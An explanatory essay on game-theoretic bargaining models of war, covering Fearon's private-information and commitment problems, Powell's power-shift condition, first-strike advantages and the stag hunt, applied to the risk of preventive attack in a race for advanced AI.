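# Why Rival Powers Might Negotiate Rather Than Strike First over a Transformative Technology

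## Why rational rivals should prefer a bargain to a war

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars have used it to treat disputes between states as bargaining problems since Thomas Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. Some of this work deals with rivals whose relative strength is about to change, for instance because one of them is close to gaining a transformative technology. A technology is transformative in this sense if states expect it to change the balance of power between them sharply, whether or not it does. Nuclear weapons were the main twentieth-century example. Several writers now apply the same models to advanced artificial intelligence.

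A state that expects to fall behind can negotiate, try to deter its rival, or attack before the technology arrives. In theory, some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting would, because war destroys things that both want.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute a good worth 1, such as territory or the income from a new industry. If they settle, state 1 gets a share x and state 2 gets 1 − x. If they fight, state 1 wins everything with probability p and state 2 with probability 1 − p, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of the good. *War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell, uses this set-up.

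On average, war is worth p(1 − d) to state 1 and (1 − p)(1 − d) to state 2. State 1 therefore prefers a settlement to war when x is more than p(1 − d). State 2 prefers one when 1 − x is more than (1 − p)(1 − d), or equivalently when x is less than p(1 − d) + d. Both states prefer any division between those two limits, called the bargaining range, to fighting. The width of this range is d, the fraction that war would destroy.

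Suppose state 1 is rising but still weaker than state 2, with p = 0.3, and war destroys a fifth of the good, so d = 0.2. War is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to state 1 and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to state 2. Any share for state 1 between 0.24 and 0.44 leaves both states better off than war.

The settlement they reach within that range depends on who can make the last offer. Suppose state 2 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It will offer 0.24, the least that state 1 will take, and keep 0.76. (At exactly 0.24 state 1 is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it accepts.) State 1 might announce that it will fight if offered less than 0.40, but the threat is not credible. A threat is credible only if carrying it out would be worthwhile when the time came, and a state 1 that turned down 0.30 in order to fight would be giving up 0.30 for a war worth 0.24 to it. The offer of 0.24 and its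 acceptance form an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither state could do better by changing only its own. If state 1 made the offer instead, it would demand 0.44.

When both sides know all the numbers, the satisfied state prefers to concede enough to avoid war, however large the concession. If state 1's chance of winning were 0.9, state 2 would have to concede 0.72, but it would keep 0.28, compared with the 0.08 it would expect from fighting. The difference, 0.20, is again d. In this model, the balance of power affects how much each state gets but not whether they go to war.

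### Fearon's question

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set out to explain why wars happen anyway. Earlier scholars had mostly treated a motive, such as land or prestige, as the explanation. Fearon objected that a motive explains only why states are in dispute, not why they would destroy part of what they are fighting over when they could have agreed at the outset on something like the war's result.

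Fearon argued that the lack of a world government to stop states from using force is also not enough to explain war. If both sides suffer losses whoever wins, being free to fight does not by itself make fighting attractive. The common claim that war breaks out when each side expects to gain more than it loses is not enough either, because both could gain still more from a bargain. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Each can expect to gain $30 by fighting, but both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

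Fearon found two explanations that pass this test. States may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists but both sides know that one of them would later gain by breaking it. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, judge that Fearon's argument has displaced the older view in widely used textbooks and now covers civil wars and terrorism as well as wars between states.

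### Private information and the motive to bluff

Two states that disagree about their odds may see no bargaining range. Suppose state 1 puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and state 2 puts its chance at 0.7. With d at 0.2, state 1 will insist on at least 0.48 and state 2 on at least 0.56, which add up to more than the 1 available. At that value of d, the range disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 1.25. Fearon argues that rational states with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires each side to know something the other does not.

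Even a state that reasons correctly about what it doesn't know may choose to risk war. Suppose state 2 is again making a single offer, and cannot see how strong state 1 is. State 2 thinks state 1 is probably as weak as it appears, with a 0.3 chance of winning a war. But it also sees a 0.1 chance that state 1 is hiding enough strength to win with probability 0.6. A weak state 1 will accept 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while a strong one needs 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

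| State 2 offers | If state 1 is weak (9 in 10) | If state 1 is strong (1 in 10) | State 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | accepts, state 2 keeps 0.76 | fights, state 2 expects 0.32 | 0.716 |
| 0.48 | accepts, state 2 keeps 0.52 | accepts, state 2 keeps 0.52 | 0.52 |

The low offer is better for state 2 on average, though it leads to war one time in ten. A higher offer would make peace more likely, but state 2 would concede more than necessary in the nine cases in ten where state 1 is weak. The low offer remains better until the chance that state 1 is strong exceeds 6 in 11, or about 55 percent. If the offer is refused, state 2 learns that state 1 is strong, and both would then prefer any share between 0.48 and 0.68 to war. But if state 2 were known to raise its offer after a refusal, a weak state 1 would refuse too.

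State 2 can't learn state 1's strength just by asking. A weak state 1 gains 0.24 by passing for a strong one, so it would give the same answer as a strong one, and the answer would carry no information. Fearon proves a version of this result in a model where an announcement that has no direct effect on payoffs changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war. A statement is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would be reluctant to make it. Mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation at home can meet this condition, but largely because such moves carry a real risk of war.

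*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) distinguishes uncertainty about how much a rival minds the costs of fighting from uncertainty about how well it would fight. The second is a greater obstacle to peace. If both sides agree that their chances of winning are 0.3 and 0.7, a mediator can propose shares of 0.3 and 0.7. Each side will prefer its share to war, however little it minds the costs, because war always has some cost. This solution doesn't work when a state's strength is hidden. Suppose state 1 has a 0.1 chance of being strong, in which case it expects 0.48 from war. A settlement certain to prevent war must give state 1 at least 0.48 even if it is weak, because a weak state can pass for strong. That leaves state 2 with at most 0.52. If state 2 attacks at once, it expects 0.56 against a weak state 1 and 0.32 against a strong one, for an average of 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.536.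 Since this is more than the settlement can offer, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in this case.

Fearon's main illustration is July 1914. Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia would have had reason to issue them even if it was bluffing. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, meanwhile, concealed how firmly Berlin stood behind Austria, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this is why Britain's foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

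Hidden strength helped cause the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought victory nearly certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far recent reforms had improved its army. It could not use this knowledge in negotiations because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining in detail how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

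Advanced AI seems likely to fall into this harder category. Delaney's essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's two mechanisms to AI, points out that outsiders can estimate a rival's data centre capacity from satellite images but have far more trouble learning which algorithms run there, especially if developers keep their best models for internal use. Spies in the leading project would reduce this uncertainty. So the rival's strength, which the mediator in Baliga and Sjöström's example needs to know, may be the most uncertain fact.

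Private information cannot fully explain why rivals fight, though. Powell observes that civil wars often continue long after each side has learned what to expect of the other. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. He also thinks the theory does not fit the 1930s. Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it went to war as it became more certain. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's aims in the East, "I confess that I don't see any way of accommodating him". If ignorance had been the only obstacle, learning the truth should have led to a deal. Powell admits that this is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and that the evidence from before the summer of 1940 is also consistent with Hitler having misjudged British resolve. The air offensive of that summer is harder to explain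 this way, since Britain had made its position plain by then.

### A prize that cannot be divided

The model assumes that the states can split the good at any point between 0 and 1. A decisive technology looks like an exception. If whoever gets it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its preferred outcomes on its rivals and keep doing so, then x can only be 0 or 1. Both values fall outside the range from 0.24 to 0.44, so the side that would get nothing would rather fight.

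Fearon accepted that rational states could go to war over something they cannot divide, but doubted that this often happens. States can link one issue to another, or pay for what they cannot share, as the United States did when it bought Alaska from Russia. They could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Powell took the lottery idea further, noting that war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but one that destroys part of the prize. If state 1 wins with probability 0.3, state 2 wins with probability 0.7, and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize's value, then drawing lots at the same odds instead raises state 1's expected payoff from 0.24 to 0.3 and state 2's from 0.56 to 0.7. Any war, however complicated, has some odds of ending each way and destroys something, so a draw with the same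 odds and no destruction is always better for both. This holds even for leaders who enjoy a gamble, since the draw offers them the same gamble without the destruction.

So an agreement better than war exists, but whichever state loses the draw has a reason to break it. The loser holds nothing, but state 2 could still expect 0.56 from fighting, and state 1 could expect 0.24. Both know this before they draw. The objection that the prize is indivisible therefore becomes a commitment problem. Powell compares the situation to a contract dispute, in which arbitration saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court anyway.

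Rivals also have reason to doubt the promises of whichever state wins a decisive technology. Delaney argues that a rival's having advanced AI would be far more attractive than a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee to share the resulting wealth and leave other countries alone. On this account the wealth can be divided, but the power is a problem because a state with a decisive strategic advantage can by definition ignore its earlier promises. Delaney puts the chance of such an advantage above 50 percent if one country alone develops superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A reader commenting on the essay, who had also studied the question, put it below 10 percent, mainly because it would be hard to reliably disable another state's nuclear forces. If the chance is lower, the contest is closer to an ordinary dispute over how to divide the gains.

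### Promises over time

Commitment problems are about what states will do later, so the models need a way to compare present and future gains. They use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values next period's gains relative to today's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now, and a good that yields 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If state 1 fights at the start, its expected gain is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4. A peaceful share of x every year is worth 10x, so state 1 prefers peace when x is above 0.24, as before. The upper limit of the bargaining range is still 0.44. Extending the dispute over many years therefore does not change the range, as long as the odds of winning stay the same.

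A shift in the odds of winning can lead to war, and Baliga and Sjöström distinguish two kinds. In a preventive attack, a state tries to stop its rival from becoming stronger, because a rival whose odds are about to jump cannot commit to accepting today's share later. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes now because it expects the rival to attack soon and sees an advantage in going first. Delaney calls a war to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence "pre-emptive", but its motive is the coming shift in power, so by the usual definitions it would be preventive. A pledge not to attack, if others believed it, might calm a state that feared a surprise strike, but it would do little for one that feared the peace terms it would have to accept in ten years.

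### Calculating states with a single will

The argument so far treats each state as one person who weighs costs and odds correctly. Fearon acknowledged this and noted that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate label for his subject.

Lake and Wan name the rationality of decision-makers as the main challenge to the theory, citing research on the psychology of leaders. Fearon himself gave a reason to doubt that hidden strength often causes wars. If it did, one would expect leaders in a crisis to reason that an opponent who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought, and to lower their estimate of their own chances. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. Difficulty in judging a complicated military balance may therefore matter more than secrets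 about it.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects instead that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He argues that whether war breaks out is partly a matter of chance, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, the theory can be used to identify situations where war is possible, but not to predict which of them will end in war.

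Leaders may also gain from a war that is bad for their country. Powell worked out this problem formally, and models that treat the state as a single actor miss it. Suppose a ruling faction in state 1 must always pass a tenth of the national share to its domestic opponents, and would receive only that tenth if it lost office. It has a 40 percent chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. In peace it can expect to keep 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 of whatever state 1 receives. After a victory it can expect to keep 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of what is left, so with p = 0.3 and d = 0.2 fighting is worth 0.24 × 0.82, or about 0.197, to the faction. To get as much from negotiation, it needs a national share of about 0.47, but state 2 will concede no more than 0.44.

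War follows, although state 1 as a whole would do better with any share above 0.24. Powell treats this too as a commitment problem, but one inside the country, because the opposition would gain from peace but cannot bind itself to keep paying the faction once the faction has lost office. Baliga and Sjöström report a related result from a model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, in which treaties do not bind and the odds of winning are proportional to wealth. Two countries live in peace if neither leader is personally biased towards war, but not if both are.

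Domestic politics can also widen the bargaining range. If the faction had a 90 percent chance of keeping office at peace and only a 40 percent chance after a victorious war, it would accept a national share as low as 0.12, and the range would be wider than if each country acted as a whole.

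## How an expected shift in power can make attack rational

Suppose both states know that state 1 is about to gain a technology that will permanently raise its chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.7. The size of this shift, Δ, is 0.4. As before, war would destroy a fifth of the good, and with a discount factor δ of 0.9, the whole flow is worth 10 today.

If state 2 attacks this year, while its chance of winning is still 0.7, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6. If it waits and bargains, the most it could get this year is the whole good, worth 1. From next year, state 1 would have the 0.7 chance of winning, so it could expect 5.6 from fighting and would settle for nothing less. That leaves state 2 with at most 4.4 of the 10, which is worth 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96 now. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 3.96 = 4.96 to state 2, so it does better to attack.

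State 1 can expect only 2.4 from this war, so it would willingly make concessions to avoid it. It might offer state 2 a share of 0.6 every year forever. Both would prefer this deal to fighting, since it would be worth 6 to state 2 and 4 to state 1. But from next year the deal would give state 1 only 0.4 a year, when it could expect 0.56 a year from war. State 1 would then demand better terms, and state 2 would concede because it could by then expect only 0.24 a year from war. State 2 can foresee this when it hears the offer.

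State 1 also cannot compensate state 2 in full up front. State 2 needs 5.6 to stay at peace, but state 1 can hand over only 1 this year and credibly promise a further 3.96, so it falls 0.64 short.

### Powell's condition

Powell puts this reasoning in a general form. Let B be the value today of the whole flow of the good, which is 1/(1 − δ). Let M1(t) and M2(t) be what each state can secure for itself by fighting in year t. State 2 will stay at peace in year t only if it gets at least M2(t). State 1 can give it this year's good, worth 1. As for later years, state 1 will never accept less than M1(t+1), because it could get that much by force, so the most it can credibly leave to state 2 is B − M1(t+1). State 2 therefore fights if

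M2(t) > 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

Since this year's good plus the discounted value of all later years is the whole flow, 1 + δB equals B. Substituting this, and subtracting M1(t) from both sides, gives Powell's condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left side is the shift in power over one period, measured by how much more state 1 can get by force. The right side is the surplus that peace saves, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could get by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, so state 1 was short by 0.64.

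The derivation also applies to parties other than states. It requires two parties who cannot commit to a future division, who can each use force or something like it to lock in a share, who destroy part of the total if they do, and whose ability to lock in a share changes over time. Powell finds the same condition in other scholars' models of coups, long civil wars, and legislators who deliberately design a government agency badly so that their opponents cannot control it later.

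For a single, permanent shift of size Δ, the condition reduces to

(1 − d)[(1 − p) + δ(p + Δ)] > 1.

With p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, state 2 attacks once Δ passes about 0.31. If the shift were only 0.2, waiting would be worth up to 6.4 to state 2, and it would not attack. As δ approaches 1, so that the states care about next year almost as much as this one, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d and the threshold falls toward 0.25. State 2 then attacks if fighting now rather than after the shift gains it more than the war would destroy. Patience makes war more likely here because the loss from waiting comes later, and a patient state gives later losses more weight.

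The starting balance of power does not appear in the formula for very patient states and matters little for the others. State 2 may therefore attack even if it would remain the stronger side after the shift. For example, if state 1's chance of winning were about to rise from 0.1 to 0.4, state 2 could expect 7.2 from attacking now and at most 7.12 from waiting, so it would attack.

The condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. The threshold of 0.31 assumes that state 2 goes on making the offers after the shift and so keeps everything that peace saves. If state 1 makes them instead, it will concede only what state 2 could get by fighting. A shift of 0.1 is then enough. State 2 could expect 4.8 from next year on, which makes waiting worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32, still less than the 5.6 it expects from war. The threshold in this case is about 0.06. Above 0.31, then, no settlement lasts,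 while between 0.06 and 0.31 the outcome depends on who can make the offers once power has shifted. (Powell finds a similar dependence on bargaining power when the thing in dispute, such as a mountain pass, is itself a source of military strength.)

### Speed, cost and doubt

Powell describes the dangerous shifts as large and rapid. To see why speed matters, suppose that state 1's chance of winning rises by 0.1 a year, from 0.3 to 0.7. State 1 is willing to take very little during the rise because it expects to do well later. State 2 can therefore keep the whole good for four years, and waiting is worth up to 10 − 0.9⁴ × 5.6, or about 6.3, to state 2. This is more than the 5.6 it expects from war. It has no reason to attack in later years either, since its chance of winning will have fallen.

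Whether a shift in power is slow enough to avoid war depends on how patient the states are. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole flow is worth 100 and war is worth 56 to state 2, but waiting is worth at most about 46. State 2 therefore attacks at the outset, even though the yearly step of 0.1 is far below the threshold of 0.25. Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it can miss a series of small steps that add up. In this example, the four-year climb avoids an attack only if the discount factor is below about 0.94.

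Delaying a sudden jump in power, unlike spreading it out, only postpones the war. If the whole jump of 0.4 is due in three years, waiting is worth up to 5.9 to state 2, and it holds back. A year later the jump is two years away, waiting is worth 5.5, and state 2 attacks. A state that expects its position to peak and then decline faces a similar deadline for attacking. In Powell's account, Hitler said in November 1937 that Germany's relative military strength would be greatest in 1943–45 and that he would settle what he called its problem of space by then. He acted sooner, in 1939, partly because he thought Britain and France would back down again.

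The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power state 2 will tolerate. The following thresholds show this for a case where state 1 begins with a 0.3 chance of winning, so the largest possible shift is 0.7, which would make state 1 certain to win.

| Share of the good that war destroys | Threshold with a discount factor of 0.9 | Threshold for very patient states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
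| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | no shift is large enough | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | no shift is large enough | no shift is large enough |

If war would destroy at least half of what the two sides want, state 2 prefers to accept any decline in its power, even one that makes it certain to lose a later war. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious way a war could be that destructive.

The technology may also never arrive, or may not work. Suppose state 1's programme has only one chance to succeed, next year. State 2 then attacks only if the expected shift, which is the size of the shift times its probability, exceeds the threshold. A possible shift of 0.4 leads to an attack only if its probability exceeds about 0.78. Just above that level, a little more than a fifth of the programmes that provoke a war would have failed anyway. If a programme that fails has the same chance of success each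 following year, the risk to state 2 accumulates, and a yearly chance of about 0.41 is enough to lead to an attack.

### Stopping a programme or delaying it

In these models, the winner of a war takes everything, which settles the dispute for good. An attack on a laboratory, reactor or data centre, however, may only set the rival back.

Suppose state 2 could strike state 1's programme once, state 1 could not respond, and state 2 would let the shift happen whenever the programme recovered. If the strike ended the programme permanently, state 2's prospects would improve from 4.96 to 7.6, a gain of 2.64. A three-year delay would be worth about 1.37, and a one-year delay about 0.50. These gains are the largest total losses state 2 should accept from the strike, including the money spent, any retaliation, and the risk of a general war. If those losses equalled one year's income from the good,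 the strike would be worthwhile only if it delayed the shift by at least three years.

The gains from delay are also smaller if the strike makes state 1 more determined to get the technology. If state 1 had been pursuing it half-heartedly, it might put far more into the programme after an attack, which in the model would shorten the delay or raise the chance that the programme eventually succeeds. On the other hand, state 2 might use the extra years to develop the technology itself, and then the shift might never come.

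### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell describes another route to war, in which power does not shift. The models discussed so far treat armed forces as free, but a state must spend money every year to deter its rival. If it defeated the rival, it could stop spending that money.

Suppose state 1 has an income of 0.4 a year and spends 0.1 of it on its forces, while state 2 has an income of 0.6 and spends 0.15. In peace, state 1 can consume 0.3 a year and state 2 can consume 0.45. If they fight, the winner gets all the income that survives the war, 0.8 a year, and can consume all of it because it has no rival left to deter. If state 2 has a 0.7 chance of winning and is very patient, it can expect 0.56 a year from war, more than the 0.45 it has in peace. It therefore attacks, even though its forces are enough to deter state 1 and neither state expects the balance of power to change.

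State 1 cannot buy off its rival here, because after military spending the two have only 0.75 a year to consume between them at peace, and a war leaves 0.8. They would have the full 1 to share if both disarmed, but neither can commit itself to staying disarmed. For very patient states, Powell shows that at least one of them prefers to fight whenever

d < m1 + m2 + (1 − d)g,

where m1 and m2 are the two states' military spending and g is the advantage of being the one to rearm for war and attack. More exactly, g is the difference between state 1's chance of winning when it does this and its chance when state 2 does. If g is zero, war follows when the two states together spend more on deterrence than war would destroy. If g is 0.1 and war destroys a fifth of the total, military spending of just over 0.12 is enough.

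President Eisenhower weighed something like this trade-off in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. A state would face the same trade-off if it could hold back a rival's programme only by paying for new sabotage every few years.

### What the theory implies for advanced AI

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, apply this line of thought to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They ask what leaders would be tempted to do if progress towards AGI continued quickly, without trying to predict whether it will arrive.

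Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework. Three of these variables have direct counterparts in Powell's model. The character of the expected shift in power corresponds to the size and speed of Δ. The effectiveness of the available preventive strategies determines whether an attack would stop the rival or only delay it. The costs of those strategies correspond to d, although Burdette and Demelash allow for means short of the all-out war that Powell's model assumes.

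Their remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger. The model assumes it is, since state 1 always takes as much as its strength allows. If state 2 instead sees only some chance that a stronger state 1 would press its advantage, it acts as if the shift in power itself had only that chance of happening. In the example with Δ at 0.4, state 2 attacks only if it puts the chance above 0.78. This may help explain why governments are often calm about the growing power of their allies.

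According to the passages Clark quotes, the most dangerous beliefs are that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to reach AGI to keep its lead. A state that is behind may believe it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, but may not if AI systems can improve themselves and change the military balance very quickly. In the model, explosive growth and decisive advantages make Δ larger, and rapid change leaves state 2 few years of income to collect before the shift.

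Even leaders who believe all this would also need to believe, before attacking, that force could prevent the shift and that using it would not set off a general war that might bring about the ruin they feared. If they believed all of it, Burdette and Demelash write, they "might roll the iron dice". These conditions are hard to meet together. A leader who thinks AGI will be decisive but expects a strike on data centres to delay the shift by only six months, or to end in a nuclear exchange, has little to gain from attacking.

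Burdette and Demelash judged from three scenarios that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. That judgement depends on few leaders holding all the beliefs that make an attack attractive. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The version RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings, but its second finding is about preventive "attacks" where the working paper has "war".

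The finding about monopolies may seem surprising, because the usual fear is that the state falling behind will attack. Powell's model suggests one reason for it. Suppose state 1 already has the technology and a 0.7 chance of winning, but expects state 2 to acquire it next year and bring that chance back down to 0.3. State 1 is now the one in decline, and it can expect 5.6 from attacking at once and at most 4.96 from waiting, the same figures that led state 2 to attack before. The technology might also make war less destructive for the state that has it. If war would destroy a tenth of the good rather than a fifth, the drop in the chance of winning needed to make attack rational falls from 0.31 to 0.16. A state that expected its lead to last without a war would have no such reason to attack, so a short monopoly may put more pressure on its holder than a long one, though a long one is worse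 for everyone else.

One way to reduce the risk of an attack is to make attacks less effective. If AGI turns out to depend on very large computing facilities, Burdette and Demelash recommend building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that development does not rely on a few vulnerable sites. An attacker would then have to destroy more to cause a shorter delay. This protects the programme that a rival fears and leaves the expected shift in power as large as before, so it lowers the risk only because an attack would achieve less.

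Other writers put more weight on what leaders believe. Clark thinks the risk depends largely on whether heads of government take AGI seriously as a world-changing technology. He points out that advisers who explain how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, while those who say little would leave leaders unprepared. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI might make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones, but would still face many of the battlefield difficulties that make decisive victory between great powers so hard. It concludes that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree. Even if the essay is right about the technology, the danger remains if leaders don't believe it, because state 2 in Powell's model acts on the shift it expects.

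In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argue that treating the contest between the United States and China as winner-takes-all is itself destabilizing. Because the contest is about expectations, they say, each side has many opportunities to misunderstand the other during the transition. The models in this section leave out such misunderstandings because they assume that both states agree on p, d and Δ. If state 2 overestimates the coming shift, it may attack when it would have stayed at peace with a correct estimate. State 1 may not see the attack coming, because it knows its own programme is less impressive than state 2 believes.

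There have been no past AGI races from which to learn how leaders would form these estimates. RAND has tried to study the question with a game called Breakwater, in which the players' AI rivalry can lead to cyberattacks or military strikes meant to slow a competitor. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the design and the first observations from early plays. One aim of the game is to learn how beliefs about the timeline of AI development affect the risks that players are willing to take.

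## Advantages from attacking first and from inventing first

People use "first-mover advantage" for two things. An attack advantage is how much striking first raises a state's chance of winning a war. An invention advantage is how much power a state gains by acquiring a technology before its rival does. In the last section, State 1's jump from a 0.3 to a 0.7 chance of winning was an invention advantage, and neither state gained anything by attacking first.

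An advantage from attacking first can exist without an advantage from inventing first, and vice versa. Two states with identical bombers parked on open airfields have a large attack advantage and no invention advantage. A state that alone learns to make better armour gains power no matter who starts the war. A state that fears a surprise strike may have hours to decide what to do, while one that fears a rival's discovery usually has months or years.

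### When no division is safe

Suppose state 1 wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if state 2 does. The attack advantage is the difference, 2f. State 1 will leave the peace alone only if its share is at least (p + f)(1 − d), and state 2 only if its share is at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Together these demands come to (1 + 2f)(1 − d), which is more than the 1 available whenever

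2f(1 − d) > d.

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the limit on f is 0.125. If f is 0.05, any share for state 1 between 0.28 and 0.40 is safe. If f is 0.15, state 1 demands at least 0.36 and state 2 will concede at most 0.32, so no division is safe.

Fearon calls the set of safe divisions the "de facto" bargaining range, because deals better than war still exist when that range is empty. The two states cannot both strike first. If they attack simultaneously, they can expect 0.24 and 0.56, so a split of 0.34 and 0.66 is better for both. But with f at 0.15, each could do better still by attacking while the other kept to the deal.

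Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because each side can punish a betrayal later, but here the betrayal would kill the one who could punish it.

Powell treats the attack advantage as a hidden shift in power. If state 2 keeps talking instead of striking, state 1 gets the chance to strike first, and state 1's probability of winning rises from p − f to p + f, a shift of 2f. Substituting 2f for Δ in the earlier condition for very patient states, Δ(1 − d) > d, gives the inequality above. That condition applies here because the shift takes only a few days, so there is almost no discounting.

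Fearon distinguishes a first-strike advantage from two other meanings of "offensive advantage." In the first, attackers have lower costs than defenders, which narrows the range of safe divisions but creates no commitment problem. In the second, new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. States that care most about survival would then find war less attractive, and the range could widen.

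He also doubts that an attack advantage often eliminates the bargaining range. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, he finds none who reasoned that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats settled. They had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. The advantage of going first became a concern late in the crisis, and leaders weighed it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Baliga and Sjöström's survey quotes the opposite view, that the main motive for the hasty decisions that summer was fear that the enemy would land a decisive blow first. It also notes the historian Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany simply wanted to expand.

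Fearon thinks an attack advantage more often makes other causes of war worse. Take the earlier example of two states that disagree about their odds. Without an attack advantage, the bargaining range vanished once their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 1.25. With an attack advantage of only f = 0.05, it vanishes above 1.15, so a smaller misjudgement is enough to eliminate it.

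### The security dilemma and the stag hunt

When the attack advantage is smaller, some divisions are still safe, but only as long as each side trusts the other to keep to them. The table shows what each state can expect, out of a total of 1, when they have agreed on 0.34 for state 1 and 0.66 for state 2.

| What happens | f = 0.05: state 1, state 2 | f = 0.15: state 1, state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 0.34, 0.66 | 0.34, 0.66 |
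| It attacks and the other waits | 0.28, 0.60 | 0.36, 0.68 |
| Both attack | 0.24, 0.56 | 0.24, 0.56 |
| It waits and the other attacks | 0.20, 0.52 | 0.12, 0.44 |

When f is 0.15, each state does better by attacking whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When f is 0.05, each state does best if both keep the peace, but if it expects an attack, it does better by attacking too. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each stays at his post only if he trusts the rest to stay.

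In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis applied both games to international politics. He starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, and any navy that could do that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

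According to Jervis, cooperation is more likely in either game when mutual restraint brings larger gains, exploiting a restrained rival brings smaller gains, mutual hostility brings larger losses, and each side is more confident that the other will cooperate. He gives most weight to the loss a state suffers if it holds back and its rival does not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it would still have time to stop an aggressor whose intentions had become clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs.

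Sometimes officials never consider the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about rival British and Russian railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

### Reciprocal fear

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960) begins its analysis of surprise attack with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. States could reason the same way. A temptation to strike first that is too small to make either side attack might grow as each side adds the other's fear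 to its own.

Schelling asked whether this chain of reasoning could turn a small danger into a large one if both sides calculated correctly. He gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, because of a false alarm, irrationality or a secret preference for war. Each side then decides whether that probability alone is enough to justify striking first.

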